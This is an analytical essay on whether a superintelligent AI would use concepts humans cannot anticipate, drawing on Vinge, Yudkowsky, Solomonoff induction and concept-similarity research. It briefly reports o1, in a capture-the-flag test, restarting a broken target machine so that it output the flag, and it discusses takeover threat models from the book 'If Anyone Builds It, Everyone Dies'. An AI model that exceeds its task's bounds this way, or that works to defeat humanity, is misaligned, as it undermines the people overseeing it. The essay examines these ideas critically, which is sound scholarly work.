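# Would a superintelligent AI think in concepts that humans cannot anticipate?

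## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Science-fiction writers, computer scientists and economists have argued for decades about what such a system would do. Some expect it to think with concepts that people lack, and perhaps could never acquire, so that its inventions and plans would surprise us in ways we could not prepare for.

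The chess program Stockfish illustrates the definition. It beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have a similar margin over humans in medicine, engineering, persuasion and the design of further AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define the term in much the same way in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add a proviso, quoted in an online review titled *Book Review*, that only problems with room to improve on human performance count. Noughts and crosses doesn't count, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can hold a perfect player to a draw.

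Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. Similarly, a toolmaker can use a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe, then use the new one to make a better one still. Unlike the lathe, which needs the toolmaker in every round, the AI system would make each improvement itself.

The other terms apply to any reasoner looking for an explanation or a plan. A driver whose car will not start might suspect a flat battery, an empty tank or a worn-out starter motor. These candidates are her hypothesis space, the set of possible explanations or plans she can consider. The probability she gives each candidate before seeing the evidence is its prior. For example, she may think a flat battery is more likely than a worn-out starter motor before she lifts the bonnet. She builds the candidates out of concepts, which are reusable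 units of knowledge. Someone with the concept of an electrical circuit can suspect a corroded terminal or a blown fuse, and can use the same concept later to work out why a doorbell doesn't ring. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding what to try next in a search, such as "start with whatever is easiest to check".

Suppose a driver's car won't start because of a fault in the immobiliser, a device that blocks the engine unless it detects the right key. If she has never heard of immobilisers, she can't find the fault by weighing the explanations she already knows. If she has heard of them but checks there last, she has the concept but lacks a good heuristic. A mechanic could teach her either one in a minute, but no explanation would teach them to a dog.

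### Five premises

No one author states the whole argument. Its parts lie in texts that span about forty years, and together they run as follows:

1. By improving itself, an AI system arrives at concepts and heuristics outside the human stock.
2. It keeps all the concepts that humans have.
3. Some of its new concepts are beyond human conception, and not merely undiscovered.
4. What people cannot conceive, they cannot anticipate.
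5. Surprises of this kind can decide outcomes that matter.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it to show that the advantage is one-sided. If a system had strange new concepts but large gaps where humans are strong, it and humans would surprise each other. A system can see everything we might try, while we miss part of what it might try, only if it has our ideas as well as its own.

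Premise 3 makes the gap permanent. If a concept is only undiscovered, somebody may discover it next year or a machine could teach it, so people are like the driver. Under Premise 3, people are like the dog for at least some concepts, because they could never learn them.

On one reading, premise 4 is a truism, because you can't predict an aeroplane if you lack the concept of one. But "anticipate" also covers vaguer foresight, which you could still have without the concept. You might predict that some new means of crossing the sea will turn up, that it will be faster than a ship, or that navies should worry. Premise 5 is needed to make the argument important, since a machine might have theories about knots that no human could ever follow, and those theories might have no significant consequences.

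The main reply, best known in the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's version, is that problem-solvers of any kind tend to arrive at the same ideas when they search for simple and useful ones. If so, a superintelligence's new ideas could differ only so much from those humans already explore, which would limit how much they could surprise us.

### Two kinds of surprise

The word "surprise" covers two different events here, and only one of them bears directly on the argument.

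A conceptual surprise is an outcome that depends on a concept the observer did not have. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, an online reference work on AI, gives a good example. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would see why it might work to bring in cold water from the river and run it over surfaces indoors. If you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would have no reason to think it would cool the house, because they would not know the facts about the world that make it work.

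The other kind is an unexpected use of a known idea. *Book Review* mentions a case from the testing of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The testers gave it a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the player must break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. The computer o1 was supposed to attack was not running because of a mistake. The model found a way to start it so that it output the text directly. The testers had not planned for that, but a network engineer would understand the trick without explanation.

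Yudkowsky points out on the Arbital page that a program that is less capable than a human overall may still do things nobody foresaw, because it may search a part of the space of options that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about AI systems outwitting their makers fit this description, so he doesn't read them all as early signs of alien thought. A surprising result is therefore weak evidence that a system is smarter than we are, and even weaker evidence that it has a concept we lack.

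The air conditioner example also has limits. Yudkowsky offers it as a case of strong uncontainability, which means that we would not recognise an agent's successful plans as successful even if we saw them in advance. But he attributes the householder's trouble to missing facts, and nothing in the story suggests that a bright person of the eleventh century could not have learned them with a teacher and some time. The example therefore supports premise 4 well, at least when there is no time to teach those facts, but it supports premise 3 very little.

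### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is an anecdote from Vernor Vinge. In the 1960s, as a young science-fiction writer, he worked out a plot about a machine that amplifies a man's intelligence, which included trials on chimpanzees. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he told the plot to his little sister, who found it dull except for the chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee story first and save the "important story", about the human hero, for when he was famous. The chimpanzee story appeared in March 1966 in *Analog*, the magazine John W. Campbell edited, according to the bibliography at Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*.

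Vinge never wrote the important story. In a 1987 collection, in a passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Vinge's Law*, he says that he once tried "something similar" and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The practical lesson Vinge took was that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or (his own addition) after they have gone senile. He also drew a much larger conclusion. Extrapolating a technology in the ordinary way had brought him to an "abyss", and he thought history would reach the same place once minds greater than ours existed, after which "the world will pass beyond our understanding". He wrote that Mark Twain could predict television, but that this sort of extrapolation is forever beyond a dog.

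That is premise 3 stated as an analogy, and the important word is "forever". It is weak as an argument. We know that dogs can't forecast television, but the dispute is about whether people stand to a superintelligence as a dog stands to Twain, or as Twain stands to an electrical engineer.

*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), a post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, calls Campbell's reasoning silly, since his magazine described space travel decades before NASA existed and atomic bombs before 1945. This is a fair objection to the idea that writers must have lived through something to write about it. It is a weaker objection to Vinge's argument, because those stories drew on physics that people already had, which put their writers in Twain's position. As Vinge read it, Campbell's complaint was that nobody could supply the superhuman thoughts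 themselves.

Yudkowsky summarized the lesson as what he calls Vinge's Law, that a character cannot be significantly smarter than the author. Writers can partly get around this. Larry Niven, another science-fiction writer, noticed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, though he still found superhuman intelligence very hard to write. Similarly, a real mind that ran through human ideas a million times faster than we do would be formidable for its speed, but premise 3 would be false of it.

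Premise 1 comes from a debate over a different question, whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this from late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked readers to imagine a company whose tools improve one another until the company can take over the world. He said Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so a few brilliant ideas in one place don't produce much progress.

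Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns back into an input or a change in its own structure. He attributed the success of human brains, and Engelbart's failure, to this and to the way early gains make later gains easier. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term. The two men were arguing about speed and about whether one small group could pull ahead of everyone else, and their arguments depended little on the content of the new ideas. A process can be very fast without producing any concept that a human could not follow, so the case for recursive self-improvement is at most half of the case for premise 1.

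A sceptical post at Econlib on the e-book of the debate combines premises 1 and 3 in a single sentence. It describes someone clever enough to make himself cleverer, who repeats the process until "we lesser intelligences can't even understand him anymore". The writer found this easy to imagine but saw no reason to believe it. His first objection is that we learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

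By 2015 Yudkowsky was setting out his vocabulary in the Arbital pages. He comes closest to premise 3 in the page on uncontainability, where he describes an agent that wins by using options we "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" if we glimpsed them in advance. People often fail to imagine things they could have invented, so only the last two phrases concern the limits of human minds. Even "wouldn't understand" is a weaker claim than "could never understand", as in the air conditioner example.

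The usual text for premise 4 is a companion piece, also on LessWrong. In it, Yudkowsky argues that if you could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict its moves exactly. He adds that this does not leave us helpless, because we may grow surer of the result a smarter agent will reach even as we grow less sure of its next action. He calls this state Vingean uncertainty. The chess case also shows that an agent can be unpredictable without using concepts its observers lack. Everybody watching Deep Blue knew the pieces, the rules and the aim of the game, but they could not predict the moves because they could not search as deeply. Premise 4 concerns the narrower case of options that would not appear on the observer's list at all.

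The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives a closer illustration of that. A chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The same episode also makes the counterpoint that some feats may be physically impossible at any level of intelligence. Both points can be true, since the chimpanzee's mistake about what is possible doesn't mean that everything is possible.

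### The 2025 book

Most readers will now meet these ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky founded the organisation behind the book, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and Soares is its president. According to *More Was Possible*, a hostile review in Asterisk, Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence when he founded the organisation, and only later aimed to prevent one.

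The book calls self-improvement an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI makes a smarter AI, which then works out how to make an even smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the process would eventually run into physical limits, but deny that it need do so soon. They compare it to a supernova, which does not become infinitely hot but does become hot enough to vaporise nearby planets. According to *Book Review*, they also predict that AIs will invent technologies and techniques that people are not considering. This is the book's version of premise 1, but it is a weaker claim, because a technique that nobody is considering may be a new arrangement of familiar parts.

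Premise 2 is harder to attribute to anyone. The closest match is the book's definition of superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering", which means bringing about a chosen outcome. But that definition describes performance, not concepts. A calculator does long division better than any accountant, yet it has no concept of debt. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason to doubt the premise, since they argue that training a system to predict human language need not make its internal thinking humanlike. Such a system might match humans at everything they do and still lack their concepts.

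*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence*, an answer in the online supplement that MIRI staff assembled for the book, returns to the chess argument about prediction, with Stockfish in place of Deep Blue. It argues that you can't forecast Stockfish's moves but can easily forecast that it will beat you, and that with smarter systems the moves become harder to forecast and the outcome easier.

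Premise 5 recurs throughout the chapter "We'd Lose". MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the questions the chapter addresses, including how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and whether the authors are imagining impossible science-fiction technology. An older essay on MIRI's site, *The Power of Intelligence*, makes the underlying point with the example of a brain lying in the street. You would say "Yuck!" and step round it, and nothing about the grey lump would suggest that it was among the most powerful things in the known universe.

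The reviewer in *Book Review*, who thinks the book's forecast is probably right, says it doesn't depend on such surprises. He agrees that AIs will come up with techniques nobody has considered, but thinks a superintelligence using only methods we already know about would still be able to defeat us and get what it wants.

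## Whether the machine's hypothesis space would contain ours

Premise 2 holds that a self-improving system keeps every concept humans have. If it also gains new ones, its hypothesis space strictly contains ours, meaning it includes every hypothesis we can consider and at least one more. This doesn't follow from the system being smarter than we are, as a small puzzle about a lamp shows.

Suppose a house has four switches and one lamp, and someone wants to know which switch positions light the lamp. Each switch is up or down, so there are sixteen combinations. A rule labels each combination "lit" or "unlit", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

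The lodger considers only conjunctions, which are lists of positions that must all hold at once, such as "switch 1 is up and switch 3 is down". For each switch he can require up, require down or leave it off the list, so there are 3⁴ = 81 lists. (Under the empty list, the lamp is always lit.) Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, also counts contradictory lists like "switch 1 is up and switch 1 is down". No setting satisfies these, so together they add one rule, under which the lamp never lights, for a total of 82. A computer program that considered every rule would have those 82 and 65,454 more, so its hypothesis space would strictly contain his. The gap widens quickly with more switches. For six, the formulas in *CS 3243* (2004), course slides from the National University of Singapore, give 729 lists but more than 18 quintillion rules.

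An electrician might consider a different set of rules. Staircase lights often work from several landings, and flipping any one of the switches turns the lamp on or off. With this wiring, the lamp can be lit exactly when an odd number of the connected switches are up. Mathematicians call this a parity rule. There is one for each choice of connected switches, or sixteen including the case where nothing is connected and the lamp stays dark. Five of the sixteen are also conjunctions: the rule that keeps the lamp dark, and the four under which the lamp follows one switch. The other eleven are not, because a parity rule on two or more switches lights the lamp in exactly eight settings, and a conjunction does that only if it names a single switch. Neither hypothesis space contains the other, since the lodger has 77 rules that the electrician lacks and is missing eleven of hers.

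One hypothesis space can be much larger than another without containing it. A program might consider every rule under which the lamp is lit in exactly eight of the sixteen settings. It would have 12,870 rules, about 157 times as many as the lodger, but they would include only eight of his, the ones where the lamp follows a single switch or does the opposite. If the lamp needs switches 1 and 2 both up, it is lit in only four settings, so the program can never find the rule, though the lodger can. Yudkowsky describes the same situation on Arbital when he remarks that an AI could search where humans search badly and still be less competent overall.

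### Four grades of access

So far "consider" has covered several different things. It helps to separate four grades of access to a hypothesis, each of which requires the one before it:

1. Expressible: the reasoner can state the hypothesis.
2. Weighted: the reasoner gives it a prior above zero.
3. Reachable: the reasoner can find it with the time and memory available.
4. Salient: the reasoner tries it early.

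Suppose the electrician tells the lodger about staircase wiring, so the lodger can now express the parity rule. If he is certain that nobody wired this house that way, his prior for the rule is zero. It will stay zero whatever the lamp does, because evidence multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero. If he gives the rule one chance in a thousand, enough well-chosen flips will convince him.

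Whether someone can find a rule depends on their method as well as on the number of possibilities. With four switches, the lodger can try every setting. With forty, there are more than a trillion settings, too many to try in a lifetime. But someone who has the concept of a parity rule, and assumes that the rule is one, needs only 41 trials, one with every switch down and one with each switch up on its own.

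People are slow to think of parity when it involves many features. In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn six types of rule over three yes/no features, each of which picked out four of the eight possible cases. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) ranks a rule about one feature as the easiest, followed by parity on two features, then three other types that were about equally hard, and finally parity on all three features. Parity is also maximally complex on a measure by the psychologist Jacob Feldman, discussed in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment* (2020).

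A chip designer would find this strange, because for her parity is a single basic operation. Without that operation, expressing parity for four switches takes eight conjunctions joined by "or". So what a reasoner tries early depends heavily on the operations it starts with.

A program that can express every rule still can't predict new cases if it gives all the rules the same weight. Suppose the program with all 65,536 rules has seen ten of the sixteen settings. Sixty-four rules still fit. For each unseen setting, the lamp is lit under 32 of these rules and unlit under the other 32, so the program can only guess. Riddle (1998) makes this point in course notes on the futility of learning without bias, where a vote among the surviving hypotheses always splits in half. To learn anything about new cases, a reasoner has to favour some hypotheses over others before it sees the evidence.

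### A prior over every computable hypothesis

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to favour some hypotheses without ruling out any that a computer can state. Think of a hypothesis as a program that prints the data, coded as noughts and ones. Now write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular twenty-bit program with a probability of about one in a million. Solomonoff's prior for a string of data is, roughly, the chance that a program written in this way prints output that begins with the string. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the formula as

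$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{\rho \in D_{U,b}} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}$$

Here $b$ is the string, $U$ is the computer, $\rho$ is a program and $\ell(\rho)$ is its length in bits. $D_{U,b}$ is the set of programs that make $U$ print output beginning with $b$, excluding those that just add surplus bits to a shorter program in the set. $U$ must be a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer.

Strings with short programs get high priors, and every string that a program can print gets a prior above zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach and credits it with following both Occam's advice to prefer simple explanations and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

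The formula depends on the choice of $U$, so you might expect reasoners based on different machines to consider different hypotheses. The invariance theorem limits how far they can differ. Let $V$ be another universal machine. Since $V$ can imitate $U$, there is some translator program, say $k$ bits long, that lets $V$ run programs written for $U$. Put the translator in front of any program for $U$, and you have a program for $V$ that prints the same output and is only $k$ bits longer. The prior based on $V$ is therefore never less than 2⁻ᵏ times the prior based on $U$. A translator in the other direction gives the matching limit. *Realism about the external world* (2026) puts the two limits together:

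$$c \le \frac{\lambda_V(b)}{\lambda_U(b)} \le C$$

The fraction is the prior based on $V$ divided by the prior based on $U$, and $c$ and $C$ are positive constants that are the same for every string $b$.

This counts against the simplest form of premise 2. If a person and a superintelligence were both universal reasoners, both could express every computable hypothesis and would give each one some weight. Their hypothesis spaces would be identical at the expressible and weighted grades, so neither could strictly contain the other.

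They would still start with different opinions, but this can worsen their predictions only by a limited amount. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that a reasoner who combines many predictors, and gives one of them a starting weight of $w$, never does worse than that predictor by more than −log $w$ in total. If the weight is 2⁻²⁰, the reasoner can lose at most twenty bits over its whole future, the same loss as giving even odds on twenty coin tosses that a rival called correctly with certainty.

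A machine might consider hypotheses that a universal reasoner cannot if it used a physical process that no computer can imitate. Nobody has built such a machine, but Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

The constants in the theorem can also be enormous. A translator of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, allows the two priors to differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a large constant can rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every universal machine, although even terrible choices of machine succeed in the long run. Sterkenburg points out that, for any one string, the ratio between two such priors can be "literally anything" if you choose the machines after seeing the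 string.

Two universal reasoners can share every hypothesis and still rank them very differently, depending on the universal machine each is based on. In Neth's example, you see ten zeros in a row and have to guess the next bit. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones, so you expect another zero. On some perverse universal machines, the second program is shorter, and a reasoner based on such a machine may expect a one.

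### What limited time and memory change

No person or machine can use Solomonoff's prior, because no algorithm can compute it. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 explains why any computable substitute must give zero probability to some endless string of bits that an algorithm can produce. The algorithm builds the string one bit at a time by computing which bit the prior makes more likely and writing down the other one. The prior therefore never gives the correct next bit more than an even chance, so the probability it gives the string shrinks to zero as the string grows.

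Different reasoners can have different blind spots. Neth's simplest case is a reasoner who is certain that the bits come from a fair coin. The probability it gives to a run of zeros halves with each further zero, so it gives endless zeros no weight, and a billion zeros in a row would not change its forecast for the next bit. A reasoner who is certain of endless zeros from the start would predict the same data perfectly. Neth also uses a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart to show that two reasoners whose priors have different blind spots may move towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. Real minds may therefore resemble the lodger and the electrician even at the weighted grade, each with its own gaps.

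A defender of premise 2 could reply that a superintelligence would leave out fewer hypotheses than we do because it would come closer to Solomonoff's ideal. Sterkenburg gives a good reason to doubt this. Any prediction method that an algorithm can carry out, even a very bad one, counts as an approximation of the ideal if you choose a suitable universal machine and limit on computing time.

Containment is more likely to hold when two reasoners search the same list and one gets further. Suppose each tests programs in order of length and runs each one for a fixed number of steps. A reasoner that stops at twenty bits tests about two million programs. One that stops at thirty bits tests about two billion, including the same two million. If it also allows at least as many steps for each program, it finds everything the weaker searcher finds, plus some patterns that have no description as short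 as twenty bits. The hypotheses it can reach then strictly contain those the weaker searcher can reach, and it needs only more speed and memory to reach them.

If the machine and humans reason in different languages, a machine that already has a translator can put it in front of every program and repeat the human search with some extra running time. If it had to find a hundred-bit translator by blind search, it would face 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. To reach everything that humans can reach, even a very fast machine therefore needs a good way to express what humans think, either from the start or through learning.

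A richer language can also make familiar rules easier to find. Kanade describes a quick method for learning conjunctions. The learner starts with a list of every possible requirement and, whenever the lamp lights, strikes out the requirements that the setting breaks. For a house with twenty switches, which has more than a million settings, about 2,700 observations are enough by his formula to be 95 per cent sure that the list is wrong at most a tenth of the time.

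Now suppose the lamp lights when any one of three conjunctions holds. Kanade proves that a fast way to learn such rules, if the learner must give its answer in the same form, would also yield a fast way to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Most computer scientists think no fast method exists. But you can rewrite every rule of this kind as a longer list of requirements, each of the form "at least one of these three things is true", and the striking-out method works on that list. Learning is easier in the longer form, even though it covers more rules. A system with the right extra concepts might similarly find rules that people can state but can't find in practice. Its version would make the same predictions as ours in different terms.

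Premise 2 requires reachability. Expressibility is too weak a standard, because anyone with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle carry out any program by hand, and a plan that takes a billion years to find gives nobody an advantage. Salience is a stronger standard than the premise requires, since a system that tries a human idea late, but still in time, has the idea. Salience does matter a great deal for the people facing the system, because they prepare for the things that occur to them.

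### Whether the system would keep every human concept

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to stating premise 2 than Yudkowsky and Soares do. His *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) describes the areas in which humans are competent as a strict subset of those an artificial general intelligence could learn. This follows from his definition of a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. The definition does not settle whether a system that improves itself would ever fit it.

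Yampolskiy also gives a counterexample from biology: "Humans are not a superset of all animal intelligences." We can't learn to speak animal "languages", and a dog can smell things that we can't. The one large jump in intelligence that we know about made humans far more capable than other animals without giving us all of their abilities.

His better argument is that computers can run any algorithm a human uses, while humans can't carry out every algorithm a computer uses. If human thought is a kind of computation, a fast enough machine could run all of it. But a machine that could run a program doesn't necessarily have that program. A phone, for example, can run any chess program that fits in its memory, including those that nobody has written yet.

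The strongest practical reason to expect a future system to have our concepts is that today's language models learn from human writing, in which people use their concepts, explain them to beginners and argue about where they apply. A model can't get good at predicting what a doctor or a poker player will write next without picking up a lot of what they know. In the terms used above, the text helps it to learn the translator. If a later system dropped one of our concepts from its own thinking, it could still model a person who has it, just as a general who doesn't believe in omens can predict when a superstitious enemy will refuse to march.

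That may be enough to make the advantage one-sided in a conflict, where the system mainly has to foresee what people will do. But predicting how people will use a concept is different from using it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought burning objects gave off. A historian can predict how one of them would have explained a candle going out under a glass jar, but she doesn't think of phlogiston when a candle goes out in her own kitchen. The concept is reachable for her but hardly salient, so if it had been a good one, she might miss chances to apply it. Imitation can also fail on new cases. Someone who has read enough wine reviews could write a plausible one of a famous claret, but wouldn't know what to write about an unlabelled glass.

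Better theories also discard concepts. Chemists dropped phlogiston once they understood oxygen, and they lost very little because the new theory explained nearly everything the old one had. A superintelligence might discard some of our concepts in the same way. Premise 2 would then be false as stated, but a weaker version could survive, in which the system can predict and do everything that our concepts let us predict and do. This version holds only if the replacement concepts are adequate for all of those uses, and a theory can be better overall but worse for some purpose that people care about.

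Some concepts may depend on having a human body. People arrange hues in a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red, because of the way human vision works. The wavelengths of light lie along a line, so a system with only a light meter would have no reason to arrange them in a circle, although it could learn about the circle from human writing or from the biology of the eye. A system without experience can't have the concept of red if that includes knowing what red looks like, but it can if the concept is only an ability to sort, predict and plan. The argument about surprise concerns plans, so the missing experience matters only where it supports an ability. It could do so in skills that people seldom put into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready, for example, but almost none of what she feels gets into a recipe. Robots with good sensors might learn such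 skills, but more text probably would not be enough.

### The case that AI is a "strange" intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, expect gaps of this sort to last. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they call the typical human pattern of abilities "familiar intelligence" and contrast it with the "strange intelligence" of AI, which is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. A system can even be both within a single domain, as when it has an insight beyond any human's and then makes a mistake that few people would make.

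Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are vast numbers of both, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. They therefore reject a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. One system can't be simply "above" another if their order changes with how you weight the goals and environments. They point out that language models can beat the average human on IQ tests, but that nobody should infer from this that the models have the rest of a human's abilities.

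Chilson and Schwitzgebel's most detailed example comes from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gets it wrong. Critics often take this as proof that the program never understood the category. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer an explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. On this account, the classifier detects features we can't but lacks our ability to see that the two pictures show the same thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans fall for optical illusions, a mistake that would look just as foolish to a mind that didn't make it.

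They conclude that AI is much more likely to have a mixture of great strengths and real deficits than to outperform us at virtually every intellectual task. They expect people to remain better than AI at something as long as its architecture differs from ours. If they are right, premise 2 is false for the AI systems we are likely to meet, and humans could still sometimes surprise those systems.

However, a different profile of abilities from ours is weak evidence that a superintelligent AI would be worse than us at any of them. A professional decathlete may be much better at sprinting than at throwing the javelin and still beat an amateur in all ten events. The deficits of current AI are also poor evidence about a system that can search for its own weaknesses and train on them. One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples, chatbots that struggle to count, comes from an account of models as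 old as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Moreover, their claims are about abilities, and lacking an ability doesn't always mean lacking a concept. A robot might know everything about eggs and still drop one because its fingers are clumsy.

A strange intelligence could still be dangerous if it never acquired some human concepts. Yampolskiy, who believes in containment, says that an AI needs to be superior to humans only in a few strategic domains to be dangerous. Humans and the AI would then surprise each other, but humans might not surprise the AI in the domains that mattered.

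### Comparing the concepts of people and models

Researchers can measure how far current models organise concepts as people do, commonly with representational similarity analysis. People and a model judge the same items, say a few hundred words. The researchers calculate the distance between every pair of words, separately for the people and the model, and check whether the pairs that are far apart for people are also far apart for the model. Two raters can use a scale quite differently and still have a similar structure.

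In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five language models and twenty people rated 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. The models' ratings had broadly the same structure as the people's, and the larger models came closer to the human structure than the smaller ones. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.000025), but model size accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.158), and the improvement was uneven across the ten dimensions. The analysis also appears to count each pairing of a model with a person as a separate data point, which gives a hundred points from only five models. Those five models could easily differ in something other than size, so the trend is suggestive at best.

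*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports two studies on harder material, sentences with figurative meanings. GPT-4, released in 2023, matched human judgements best, but every model had trouble with sentences that made no sense. People's judgements clustered more tightly than any model's, with a mean distance of 11.17. Models and people generally agreed more in the second study, after the researchers revised the instructions to ask for a numerical rating and a brief justification. Some of the apparent difference in concepts may therefore come from how the models interpreted the task. Much stronger models than GPT-4 now exist, so the remaining gap may also be out of date.

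Other experiments bear on which concepts come easily to models, a question closer to salience. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), language models had to infer an unknown numerical concept from labelled examples. They did better when the concept had a short definition in a simple language of logic and arithmetic, which resembles the human preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set the internal values of plain neural networks at random and looked at which yes/no rules, like those for the lamp, resulted. The probability of getting a rule fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

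Sterkenburg warns against reading this as evidence that networks approximate Solomonoff's prior. The experiment measured simplicity with a particular compression method, and any predictor favours simplicity by some standard. People and networks could both favour simple rules but by different standards, as the electrician and the lodger differ over whether parity is simple. The language-model result is better evidence of a shared order of search, because its measure of simplicity comes from research on human learning.

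All of these tests start from human words or from rules that humans designed. They can show that a model lacks one of our concepts, but they are poorly suited to finding concepts that are new to us. Rating words on ten dimensions that researchers chose, for example, cannot record a concept outside those dimensions. To find such concepts, researchers have had to look inside systems that already outplay people, such as the chess program AlphaZero.

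## Whether some concepts are beyond any human's grasp

People may be able to learn a concept that researchers find inside a machine, even if no person has used it before. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that a superintelligence would have some concepts no person could ever learn. Two ordinary situations are easy to mistake for this one.

Sometimes an idea is easy to understand, but nobody has thought of it yet. Anyone who sees a wheeled suitcase understands it at once, but wheeled suitcases were rare until the 1970s, long after people had both wheels and suitcases.

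Yudkowsky uses the term "strong uncontainability" for cases where people would not recognise that an idea works even if they saw it. His example is an eleventh-century householder shown a sketch of an air conditioner. To see that it would work, the householder would first need to learn how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

A patient teacher could explain these things to him. He already knows that a wet cloth cools his skin as it dries. The teacher could tell him that, in much the same way, a liquid inside the machine turns to vapour in pipes that pass through the warm room. A pump then squeezes the vapour until it turns back into liquid in other pipes outdoors, where it gives up the heat. Electricity would take longer to explain, but children learn about it at school.

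A chimpanzee might learn to press the air conditioner's switch on a hot day, but nobody could teach it why the room gets cooler. Yudkowsky raises this comparison himself, but leaves open whether a superintelligence would have methods that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them work. Premise 3 is true only if it would have such methods.

Yudkowsky's arguments for strong uncontainability don't settle that question. He points out that people a thousand years ago could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth century, though they belonged to the same species as the inventors, and he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. He also argues that some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and still poorly understood. He thinks uncontainability varies by subject. For example, we know enough chemistry to be confident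 that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, however clever the chemist. These are good reasons to expect surprises in some fields, but the difference between people of two centuries is in what they know, which can be taught.

The ability to learn a concept helps little without a teacher and enough time. A sixteenth-century army could in principle have learned how a nuclear weapon works, but it would still have lost a war against a country that had one. Premise 3 therefore has less bearing on who would win a sudden conflict than on whether study or explanation could ever close the gap in understanding.

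### The case for cognitive closure

The best-known philosophical arguments for permanent limits on human thought are about science, not AI, and they rely heavily on comparisons with animals. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory that it cannot come to grasp through its ways of forming concepts. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and we can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as electrons. McGinn says that minds, like bodies, are biological products with their own strengths and weaknesses, and that nothing guarantees ours can grasp everything real.

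This establishes a possibility. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that some closure is bound to exist. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, breaks his argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can hold only some beliefs.
3. A mind that can hold only some beliefs must be unable to think some true and non-trivial things about the world.
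4. So there are true and non-trivial things that humans cannot think.

Fodor thought the first step was obvious, because things with no real structure, such as bricks, don't have beliefs or learn anything. His wider theory was that all our basic concepts, including that of a proton, are innate, and that we form new concepts only by combining basic ones. He saw no guarantee that the concepts needed for a true science were among the possible combinations. Vlerick finds the theory very implausible, and asks whether Aristotle was born with the building blocks for protons and computers.

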